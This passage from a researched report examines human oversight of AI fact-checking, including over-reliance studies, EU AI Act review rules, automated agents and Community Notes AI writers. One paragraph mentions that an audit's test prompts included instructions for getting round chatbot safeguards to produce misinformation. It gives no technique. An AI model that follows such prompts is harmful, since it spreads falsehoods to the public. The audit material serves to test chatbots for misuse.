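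Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations built around evidence are less misleading than free-standing summaries. The comparison only partly supports this, because all three groups could read the documents. It shows that explanations did no extra harm when people could open the evidence, but not how much worse people would have done without it. The explanations also replaced some reading. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

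Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional model. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

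According to Warren and colleagues, though, people in that experiment clicked a source only 22–28% of the time. The experimenters had checked that the sources were good, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing a respectable name rather than reading the page. Real pipelines also link to bad pages. One chatbot in Full Fact's trial cited fake news articles about King Charles.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, the relevant passages, and explanations from a language model. People given explanations could check quickly but were less likely to detect errors. The task is closer to clerical work than to fact-checking, so the agreement with Si and colleagues' results is more informative.

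Evidence can also mislead people. Warren and colleagues removed source names to avoid bias, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of reliability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a system could be highly persuasive by picking evidence selectively or quoting it out of context. This is a particular concern with out-of-context images. If a pipeline accepted the Lahore photo because it had found real coverage of 11 September, every link would lead to genuine coverage, and the reader would have to check whether any of those pages carried the same photo.

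None of the experiments that gave people evidence in this way used image-text claims. The volunteers who judged pictures with COVE's or MAD-Sherlock's output could not look at the pages it drew on. Recovered context helped the students in the COVE study, and it probably works similarly to evidence. No one has tested whether people would open a link and discover that part of the context is wrong.

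### Stated uncertainty, and judging first

Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty percentage was above 50, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. But the percentage was no guide to whether a verdict was right, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with high percentages were wrong as often as those with low ones. Since language models tend to be overconfident, showing an uncorrected percentage would make readers less careful with some of the verdicts that most need checking.

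Explaining the uncertainty in words did not help noticeably, and one participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused". In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, an "unsure" verdict from ChatGPT even raised belief in false headlines by 9.12 points and willingness to share them by a similar amount. This result is fragile because only two headlines were in this category. Still, readers who see many posts marked "false" may plausibly take "unsure" as mild support. A pipeline that returns "not enough evidence" to the public, rather than to an expert, could make some falsehoods more believable.

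Another idea is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong answers but got no better at telling them from right ones. The two image-text studies are consistent with that lack of improvement. Lakara and colleagues' volunteers all judged each pair and rated their confidence before reading the explanation, and half of them still switched to the wrong answer on the true caption. Neither study compared judging first with seeing the verdict immediately, so judging first may have helped somewhat.

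People were better at catching explanations that contradicted themselves. When participants in the study by Si and colleagues rejected a wrong explanation, they had noticed a contradiction in 40.7% of cases. One explanation labelled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave his place of death as a Massachusetts town and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistencies, and people relied less on those. Conflict between separate explanations may have a similar effect. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes two crowdsourcing experiments, on COVID-19 and on politics. Explanations generally helped people, but how much depended on whether the explanation of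 a post's content agreed with the explanation based on its social context.

Explanations are an unreliable safeguard because they help people notice a mistake only when the system makes it visible, such as by contradicting itself. A system that wrote better explanations would contradict itself less often, but it might not be right more often about breaking news. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that improving this takes outside information suited to the subject. For a picture, that would mean the original page, its date and its caption.

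### What happens when the AI is taken away

Regular use of an AI fact-checker might also change how well people judge claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for four weeks. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged four news pictures with headlines, two real and two generated by AI. They then discussed each one with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged the same items again, then new ones without help.

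Rani and colleagues first tried the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants never saw it give a wrong verdict. With its help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. Those who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with a right one kept it in almost 99%. These figures show how persuasive the chatbot was, but a wrong chatbot with the same manner might have been persuasive too.

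Accuracy on the new items that people judged alone at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from AI-generated items, which people increasingly took to be real, while judgements of real news stayed about the same. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", but the week 0 test also came after a session with the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, is a better measure of lasting skill. Measured this way, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so skill may not have declined at all.

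The study therefore gives good evidence that people did not learn to spot fake news, and weaker evidence that they lost an ability they had. Rani and colleagues think that tiredness or short-term dependence explains part of the drop within sessions. They also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and such a group might have declined too, for example through boredom or because the later items happened to be harder.

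About a quarter of the participants came to feel that the AI was teaching them, although performance across the study did not improve. The study sorts people into five types based on their written answers, but the types overlap. For example, it uses one participant's remark about being "fairly passive in this process" to illustrate both the growing sceptics and the people who became dependent. The logs give a clearer sign of reliance, since the share of participants' messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%.

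Rani and colleagues also looked at which kinds of conversation were associated with better judgement. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly worse at detecting fake items while it was helping them and somewhat better afterwards. They suggest that a chatbot could teach people more by asking questions than by giving answers. This is reasonable to test, but the evidence is a few correlations out of dozens, some of which would look significant by chance. Guiding questions were also most strongly associated with people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session. Perhaps the questions taught people something that lasted between sessions, or people who were already good at the task received more questions.

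Newsroom staff who mostly approve verdicts may lose the practice they need to catch a bad one. Rani and colleagues cite a study of doctors who became worse at detecting cancer unaided after using an AI tool. Fact-checkers may keep more of their skill if they still trace some pictures themselves, but none of these experiments followed professionals over time.

### Professionals and newer models

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowdworkers who judged unfamiliar claims for a small payment or as volunteers. Professionals have more practice and a reputation to protect. In the MAD-Sherlock study, journalists' accuracy rose from 70.0% to 82.2%, AI academics' from 60.7% to 79.3%, and everyone else's from 56.7% to 71.7%. The journalists were the only group to end up more accurate than MAD-Sherlock alone, and their confidence rose least. That suggests they used the explanations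 more critically, but the groups were small, and Lakara and colleagues report switches to wrong answers only for all 30 participants combined. The journalists also couldn't go online to use reverse image search, the tool most likely to have exposed both errors.

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested both lay people and experts in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, explanations in ordinary language made people as accurate as professional journalists at detecting untrustworthy articles, but could also lead them to over-rely on the system. *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations*, which tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, reports that explanation features made the system seem more useful and easier to understand. *Beyond Transparency*, which also tested crowdworkers and journalists,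 reports the same kind of improvement in people's impressions, but no consistent improvement in how well humans and AI performed together. A newsroom that asks its staff whether they like the explanations could therefore get a favourable answer without learning whether the explanations help staff catch more errors.

The most realistic test with professionals used videos. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes role-play exercises in which 24 American journalists verified videos during breaking news. They could use DeFake, a detector built for journalists, alongside their usual methods. The researchers worried that a wrong result could lead a journalist to publish a fake or dismiss a genuine video. Letting journalists use their own methods is closer to newsroom work than a form with ten pictures, although a detector's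 score differs from a written explanation.

The models in these studies are also old. Si et al. and DeVerna et al. used GPT-3.5, the MAD-Sherlock and MIT studies used GPT-4o, and even Warren et al.'s 2026 experiment used a small open model so that others could repeat it. Newer systems make fewer errors, and someone who sees one wrong verdict in 20 has less reason to stay alert than Warren et al.'s participants, who saw one in two. This is more worrying because participants in that experiment who trusted the AI more used the evidence less.

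As a system becomes more accurate, a reviewer can also more easily make its results worse. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 78% for the model alone. They corrected 35% of the model's errors but overturned 13% of its correct verdicts. If a newer system judged 950 of every 1,000 claims correctly and people corrected and overturned its verdicts at the same rates, they would fix about 18 errors and introduce about 124.

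Those rates come from crowdworkers who had little besides the explanation to go on, and a professional with the sources open should do far better. But at that level of accuracy, even a reviewer who caught every error would improve on the system's overall accuracy only by wrongly overturning fewer than one in 19 of its correct verdicts. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so stopping one dangerous rumour could still outweigh several wrongly overturned verdicts.

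## What should the expert do, and what can be left to the pipeline?

Experts can do more than review finished verdicts, and fact-checkers ask for a different kind of help. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professional fact-checkers with two to twelve years' experience, working in Argentina, India, Ireland, Nigeria, Poland, Ukraine, the United States and Zimbabwe. They asked each to talk through a recently checked claim and explain where software helped. Most welcomed help with searching, provided they could check it, but doubted that software could decide whether a claim was true.

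Ten people is a small sample, and their complaints about particular tools are out of date because the interviews took place in mid-2024. But the last two interviews produced no new themes, and the working habits people described don't depend on which model is current.

### What fact-checkers need from a pipeline

All ten fact-checkers stressed that a fact-check must link to its sources and tools so that readers can repeat it. One Polish fact-checker spells out every step, including which page of a database to open. Fact-checkers in Poland, Nigeria and India favoured free tools partly because their readers can use them too. A pipeline that gives no links does not meet this standard, even when its verdict is correct.

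Published fact-checks leave out dead ends so that readers can follow the argument. An expert who checks a pipeline also needs to see those dead ends, including the search terms it tried, the pages it opened and the reasons it rejected some of them. A pipeline should therefore produce a log for the expert as well as an explanation for the public. Of the systems described earlier, DEFAME comes closest, with its running report.

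The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to match what the software did. Some would accept a simplified account if it helped readers, while an American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Ordinary software can remove that worry for searches by recording each query as it runs. But a language model's account of how it weighed the evidence may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so the expert has to weigh the evidence from scratch.

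Fact-checkers also want primary sources, such as court documents, raw data or the person who first made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news reports because they add interpretation. For a photo, the primary source is the photographer's upload or the agency's caption. Pipelines mostly gather news articles, Wikipedia passages and other pages that search engines rank highly.

Several interviewees found confidence percentages unhelpful. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked the director of a Polish organisation. Another Polish fact-checker said a bare number would make him more sceptical. He would rather have the reason for the doubt, for example that a report's author has often had to retract papers. But an Indian fact-checker found a detector's score reassuring when he already half suspected a picture was AI-generated. The cost rule for referral needs a probability,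 but software can use it to route claims and show the expert the reason for doubt instead of the number.

Developers of research tools often simplify their data by merging labels such as "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information". The merged label is less useful to fact-checkers, who need to explain which part of a mixed claim is true but find another source for an unproven one.

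### Choosing claims and matching old ones

Full Fact relies on software most heavily at the start of the process. Its tools monitor newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records, label each claim by type and topic, and score how much it is worth checking. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), its AI team asks language models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text contains the answer, but never asks them whether a claim is true.

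During the 2024 British election campaign, these tools processed over 136 million words in 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts (Full Fact, 2026). Full Fact issued about 217 verdicts, roughly one for every 660 items. No human team could have read all that material, so the search would have been much smaller without software.

Ranking a dangerous claim too low is far worse than ranking a trivial one too high, which wastes only a fact-checker's glance. Nobody notices the mistake, because nobody looks at the low-ranked claim. An editor can check for this with little effort by reading a small random sample of low-ranked posts each week. A ranking by reach would bury a post like the Abuja picture, which had few views. Full Fact's tools also work on sentences, so they can score little in a photo with the words "we remember 911".

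Software can also check whether a new post repeats a claim that someone has already investigated. An early version of Full Fact's matching tool often confused different people or places, so the engineers added a component that compares names. Full Fact has since added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and so is easier to adapt to other languages.

Images help match posts to existing fact-checks because fact-checkers often reproduce the original image in their articles. But *Multimodal Fact-Check Retrieval*, an article from the Slovak research institute KInIT, reports that fact-checkers tend to cross out misleading text in the image or shrink it in a screenshot, which makes it hard for standard text-recognition software to read. Multimodal models cope better but sometimes invent text.

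A missed match means someone repeats old work. A wrong match is worse, because it attaches a respected organisation's fact-check to a post it doesn't concern. An expert can usually catch this in seconds by comparing the two posts. When only the picture is the same, the software should carry over the picture's history but not the verdict, since the new caption may be accurate.

### Tracing, dating and locating the picture

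A pipeline can run several reverse image searches and line up the results faster than a person can. Mistakes at this step also do the most damage, because every later step depends on the results. Wrong or missing facts about the picture caused nearly all of COVE's errors on real posts.

The expert's workload depends on what the search found. If it returned a likely original, the expert can open the page and compare the two pictures, as Lead Stories did with the doctored Pentagon photo. If it returned nothing, the expert has to try other search engines or search by keyword in the local language, which takes longer. A list of what the pipeline already tried at least keeps the expert from repeating those searches.

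Dates need particular care because the earliest copy of a photo online shows only the latest date it could have been taken. A copy from 2013 proves that the photo doesn't show an event in 2026, but a photo with no earlier copy isn't necessarily new, since it may have sat on someone's phone for years. A pipeline should therefore show whether a date comes from the photographer's caption or from the photo's first appearance online, because an expert can't tell which from "3 May" alone.

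A location estimate is most useful when it comes with a feature that the expert can compare with other photos of the place, such as a shop sign, a bridge or which side of the road cars drive on. An estimate of the country alone is weak evidence. For example, DEFAME gave a misleading one for the picture of the Slovak prime minister. For video, a Polish fact-checker similarly wanted a timestamp and screenshot of the suspicious moment, so that she could check it herself and show it to her readers.

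### Judging sources and contacting witnesses

The fact-checkers said they judge a source by its relevance, its method, the period it covers and how much someone has altered the data. They also compare sources with one another, whereas automated tools tend to assess each document on its own. A pipeline can therefore count ten copies of a hoax as ten sources. Software can reduce this risk by grouping near-identical pages and sorting them by date. The expert can then read the earliest page and check whether any of the others has independent evidence.

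The Ukrainian journalist tested ChatGPT with questions about Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers. The director in Poland had more success when he uploaded a long document and asked questions about it. This was a sensible division of labour because he had already decided the document was worth reading and could check each answer against its text.

Sometimes no document contains the answer and a fact-checker has to ask someone. The Ukrainian journalist wrote to environmental experts to ask whether a figure was realistic. Full Fact's software once flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening, but the correction depended on people being willing to answer. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and then contacted a newspaper, which published its own correction.

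The expert should decide whom to contact and how, while the pipeline identifies what evidence is missing. None of the pipelines described so far contacts anyone, and a mistake in doing so can hurt someone directly, for example if a careless message reveals who photographed a protest. REVEAL's "not enough evidence" on the Cuttack hospital claim would have been more useful with a note that the hospital or the photographer could say when the work took place. Warren and colleagues consider it hard for software to produce such a note, because it has to recognise that evidence is missing and then work out which evidence.

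### Wording, publishing and correcting

Fact-checkers found it difficult to explain how they arrive at a verdict, and some mentioned instinct. One Polish organisation requires the whole team to agree before it publishes an article, to guard against bias. An American journalist recalled repeating a fact-check about seven times as drafts of a story changed. If a single expert signs off a pipeline's verdict, that verdict therefore gets less scrutiny than some newsrooms give their own staff's work.

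Labels such as "false" are easy to remember but leave out detail. Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica instead write their verdicts as one or more sentences, which can state that a photo is real but shows a different event. A pipeline can draft such a verdict, but the wording may go beyond the evidence, for instance by implying that the person who posted the photo lied. An expert can look for evidence for each factual statement in the draft and delete any statement that has none.

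Full Fact's staff write the articles themselves, and colleagues review and edit them. Some interviewees whose first language isn't English use chatbots to polish or summarise articles. One uses ChatGPT to write video scripts. An automated summary can turn "we found no evidence that this happened" into "this did not happen", so someone should read the text after the last automated edit, even if an expert approved an earlier version.

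After a fact-check is published, software is good at finding repeats of the claim. Full Fact's tools found several members of parliament repeating a misleading claim about migrant numbers, and staff then asked for corrections. The same method could trace where a mistaken fact-check has spread. An expert should still decide whether a published verdict was wrong, because someone who complains needs an answer from a person with the authority to change the article.

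### Where a human can enter

Involving a person may take the least effort at the start, and that person doesn't need to be an expert. *MAFT-AH* (Matsunaga, Oiso and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese system developed at the electronics company NEC and the University of Tokyo. It first converts any pictures, audio or video into text. A language model then checks whether the submission contains a clear claim and enough background, and prompts the user for more only if it doesn't. Another model call turns the result into a list of tasks. A supervising agent chooses tools for each task, such as web search or reverse image search, and decides when the investigation has covered the plan. The last model writes a report with one of five verdicts and a separate list of evidence. The developers expect a person to make the final judgement.

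In a test on text claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated, MAFT-AH received each claim and its date. If the model found a claim ambiguous, it asked for clarification, and a program answered with the speaker, medium and country from the dataset. MAFT-AH reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ClaimCheck, a similar pipeline that asks no questions, and 69.0% for GPT-5.1 alone.

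The gain may be smaller in practice. The simulated user always knew the answer, and the test left out images and the tools for analysing them. The scoring also helped MAFT-AH, which doesn't distinguish refuted claims from those with conflicting evidence, because the researchers accepted its "false" and "inaccurate" verdicts for both. They mention no such allowance for ClaimCheck, so the scoring may explain part of the 5.8-point gap.

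The idea should still work for pictures. Someone who submits the Lahore photo can say which account posted it and when, and a date of 11 September makes it clear that "911" doesn't mean the emergency number. A pipeline should treat such replies as leads to check, since users can be mistaken or dishonest.

Referral brings in an expert later, when the pipeline can't settle a claim. This uses expert time well but works only if the pipeline detects its own uncertainty, which GPT-4o-mini mostly failed to do on claims Snopes had left open. A newsroom can partly protect itself by also referring claims on certain subjects, such as those that could provoke violence, however confident the pipeline is.

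Whether it is safer for experts to approve every verdict depends on the number of verdicts. Suppose a newsroom has five experts who each work eight hours a day, and tracing a picture properly takes 20 minutes. Together they can check 120 posts a day. If the pipeline produces 1,000 verdicts a day, the experts have 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to read an explanation but not to trace a picture. People who read explanations without examining the evidence tend to accept the pipeline's errors.

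Approval under those conditions is oversight in name only. The expert signs off without really checking, readers believe that someone examined the picture, and the expert gets blamed for mistakes that nobody could have found in the time available. Oversight is also nominal when the expert has plenty of time but no links to the evidence, or no authority to reject a verdict. An editor can test for this by adding some verdicts known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

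Full Fact issued 217 verdicts during the 2024 campaign, about five a day, which is slow enough for experts to check everything. But expert time is getting scarcer. Full Fact cut 11 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, at the end of 2025 after Google withdrew funding (Press Gazette, 2026).

An audit takes a random sample of verdicts after the pipeline has issued them. If a share e of the pipeline's "true" verdicts are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is

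(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. Finding no errors in an audit of 300 approvals is fairly strong evidence that fewer than one in 100 is wrong. Researchers paid $7.50 per claim to have chatbot statements checked from scratch. At that rate, the audit would cost $2,250, or more if each check means tracing a photo. The auditor needs a separate sample of "false" verdicts to estimate the rate of false alarms, which can't be inferred from the rate of misses.

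Audits find errors too late to prevent them, and an audit of 300 out of 10,000 approved posts would have only a 3% chance of including any particular dangerous one. Audits are still valuable alongside referral because they can reveal confident mistakes that the pipeline would never refer, and they measure the error rates that the referral rule depends on. In the example newsroom, the five experts could spend their day on 100 referred claims and 20 audits, with the full 20 minutes for each.

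### Who answers for a published verdict

The fact-checking networks assign responsibility to organisations. Only legally registered organisations that exist to fact-check can sign the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), so a pipeline can't be a member and the organisation that uses it has to answer for the result. The code also requires members to disclose their methods, according to the IFCN's report on a February survey (2026). This suggests that an organisation should say when it relied on a pipeline to trace a photo. Some members have written their own rules for AI. The *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025) from Faktograf, a Croatian member, has separate sections for editorial work and for administrative and technical work.

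Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text, and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, to disclose this. They are exempt if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

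The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a fairly high standard for human review. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" don't count. For example, a site fails the standard if a second AI system edits the articles and a human only checks the grammar. An expert with 2.4 minutes per verdict would probably fall short too. The guidelines, which the Commission approved on 20 July 2026, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

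The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A newsroom that approves a fact-check and then has a chatbot add a summary must therefore review the summary or label it. Likewise, the Commission lists an AI-assisted translation as exempt when a human has reviewed it.

The organisation is responsible under this article. Journalists who use an AI system on their employer's instructions are not separate "deployers", the Act's term for those who use AI systems under their own authority. The publisher can't transfer its duty to label the text to the employee who clicked "approve". It must also make the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

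Signatories to a voluntary EU code of practice from June 2026 commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures, which favours those with good ones.

Article 50(4) also applies to organisations outside the EU that expect people in the EU to use their AI output, so a British fact-checker with European readers may have to comply. A news summary that only the person who prompted the chatbot can see isn't published text, so the rules don't cover it, and the same reasoning would apply to a private answer about a photo. A chatbot's reply under a public post looks much more like publication, though the company could meet the requirement with a label.

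Article 50(4) therefore doesn't require an expert to approve AI fact-checks. A platform can publish thousands of verdicts that no human has examined if it discloses that AI wrote them. Publishers have an incentive to do real review because the exemption then lets them leave the label off, but readers of a reviewed fact-check may not learn from this rule that AI helped to write it. For IFCN members, the duty to disclose methods may fill that gap.

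## Does the "assistant only" rule still hold for the AI agents of 2026?

EU law lets publishers release AI verdicts that no expert has read, as long as they label them, so the case for keeping an expert in charge depends on what the expert adds. The "assistant only" rule comes from papers about weaker systems. When Tonglet and colleagues argued for it, their pipeline ran on Llama 3 and rejected about two thirds of the accurate captions on real posts. The rule is harder to defend for the agents of late 2026, in which a language model plans its own searches and decides when it has enough evidence.

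### Eighty-two photos overnight

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers. His post *Manual fact-checking is over* (23 November 2026) describes an agent that he built in about a month and tuned on a couple of hundred examples. He ran it overnight on 82 new photos from X, some authentic and some fake, some with honest captions and some without, and it was finishing the next morning. One person spending 20 minutes on each photo would have needed more than 27 hours.

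One post showed two children, supposedly the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez in 2004, holding copies of the video game *San Andreas* in a shop, on an outing they had recreated in 2026. The agent traced the pictures to an earlier post, from 19 November. It then found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, so they would have met around 2009. The agent also noticed that the children hold PlayStation 2 copies, but the shelves behind the boy hold green Xbox copies. The game's maker had announced that the Xbox edition would reach North American stores on 7 June 2005, after the supposed outing. The agent concluded that the outing was a fabrication and that the maker of the picture was unknown. It linked to the posts, the interview and the release announcement.

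An expert could confirm both dates in a few minutes, and either one is enough to reject the claim. The agent also cited distorted lettering on the game cases, which is weaker evidence because heavy compression garbles text too. It could not read SynthID watermarks, and Caulfield notes that this picture had one, but the dates refute the claim without it.

The agent was more cautious in another check, of a picture of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened. Caulfield spent thirty seconds adding a watermark test, which came back positive. Unlike a cruder pipeline, the agent did not take this to mean that the picture was false. It left open which part of the picture AI had made or changed. It also found an auction house's photo of Kennedy wearing a real brace, and a medical review that describes the brace's role in his death as disputed.

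Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. He also writes that the output "requires human validation", so he expects manual searching to end but experts to keep the final say.

Caulfield went through all 82 checks and calls them brilliant, but he doesn't report how many verdicts were wrong, how many photos were genuine, or whether the agent rejected any genuine ones. The three checks he prints all concern pictures that AI had made or altered, so they can't show how the agent treats honest posts. Even if he had found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). Many of the checks also drew on older fact-checks. Caulfield rightly considers this normal, but it means some of the agent's verdicts depended on earlier human work.

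### The posts nobody checks

*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) points out that professional and volunteer fact-checkers don't have time to verify most content. Rejecting unreviewed machine verdicts on ordinary posts therefore usually means leaving those posts with no verdict at all.

Volunteers fill only part of the gap. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* examined Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a corrective note from users, compared with 20.5% on X. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which notes on X appeared late, after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. In the worked example of the cost rule, referral stopped being worthwhile once 70% of the harm came before the answer.

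X has gone furthest in using AI to close this gap. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs that draft Community Notes. Volunteers still rate every draft, and X shows a note only if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one program, built by their own team at SpaceXAI, wrote 52% of the notes that reached readers in June 2026. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

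They conclude that AI adds notes that people wouldn't have written. The 42% doesn't quite show that, because the program was often the first to propose a note, and a volunteer who finds a decent draft may rate it instead of writing their own. The daily number of helpful notes, from people and programs together, rose by 86% in about a year, which is better evidence.

The AI-written notes seem to be good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI's notes a larger share of helpful ratings, and the gap was about ten percentage points in the centre. The AI's advantage was smaller on posts with images than on text-only posts, and it had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. However,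 these ratings measure helpfulness, and raters could find a fluent note with respectable links helpful even if it was wrong.

According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 18.0% of AI notes reached the public in the first seven months, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the vast majority of both never got enough ratings. AI had made notes easier to draft, but there were too few people to approve them. Any system that needs human approval for each verdict will be limited in the same way, however fast the software becomes.

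The best reply is that most unchecked posts are honest. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 with web search made errors at the same rates as on VERITAS, equivalent to misjudging about one in 25 acceptable claims and one in 20 misleading ones. On a feed of 1,000 posts, 10 of them false, it would issue nine or ten correct warnings and about 40 wrong ones. If half the posts were false, as seems roughly true of the posts X users ask Grok to check, it would issue 475 correct warnings and 20 wrong ones.

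Scale is therefore a good argument for putting unreviewed warnings on posts that readers already doubt, but a weak one for labelling a whole feed. X's system works this way, giving AI writers posts that users have flagged or questioned. The argument also doesn't extend to "true" labels, because any falsehood the system missed would be labelled true.

### People already ask chatbots

A rule for publishers doesn't apply to people who ask a chatbot about a post. They get unreviewed answers, and two tests from 2026 gave seemingly contradictory results on whether those answers are good enough.

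The American broadcaster NPR ran one of the two tests with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August, reports that chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. In the other test, reported in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The scoring rules for this second test come from NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*.

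| | NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | NewsGuard, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | The 6 most used in the United States | 11, including smaller ones such as Pi and Le Chat |
| Claims | 15 narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran | 10 false claims about topics in the news |
| Prompts for each claim | One neutral, one that assumes the claim is true | One neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, one meant to produce misinformation |
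| What counts as failure | A wrong or muddled answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caution; refusals to answer count separately |
| Result | About 75% debunked | More than 28% repeated |

The results are closer than they appear in the headlines. By NPR's figure, about a quarter of answers failed or were muddled. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and some of those included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. If the chatbots had failed on half of these, the failure rate on the other two kinds of prompt would have been about 17%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts on the grounds that some users do try to produce falsehoods at scale. With these prompts included, the audit is a reasonable test of misuse but a poor guide to the answers a puzzled reader gets.

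The two tests also share weaknesses. NewsGuard supplied the claims for both, and all were false, so a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly. NewsGuard counts "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a failure to debunk, although that may be the right answer for a claim that is an hour old.

NPR also found that chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. When NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. An unreviewed chatbot answer is probably better than skimming a list of links, at least for written claims like these.

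That success depends partly on experts. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about work in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce. He and others found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. NewsGuard had written reports on all 15 narratives that NPR used. When Full Fact asked AI tools about fresh claims, mostly pictures and videos, just before publishing its articles on them, it recorded dozens of major errors.

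The choice of chatbot also matters. *NewsBench* put about 3,100 political and news prompts to four models with web search and found at least one false claim in 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers, 24.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 41.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 42.9% of Grok 4.3's. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge tended to reject valid claims. Even so, the chatbots the public already uses differ almost fivefold in how often an answer misinforms.

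### When a reviewer makes the verdict worse

The rule assumes that an expert and a machine together do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

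The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. With bird photos, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

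If this carries over to fact-checking, experts should review the kinds of claims that they would check better on their own than the pipeline would. These probably include claims about photos whose history can't easily be traced without a local-language source or a phone call. They may not include the Xbox release date, which Caulfield thinks even an experienced fact-checker would have struggled to find.

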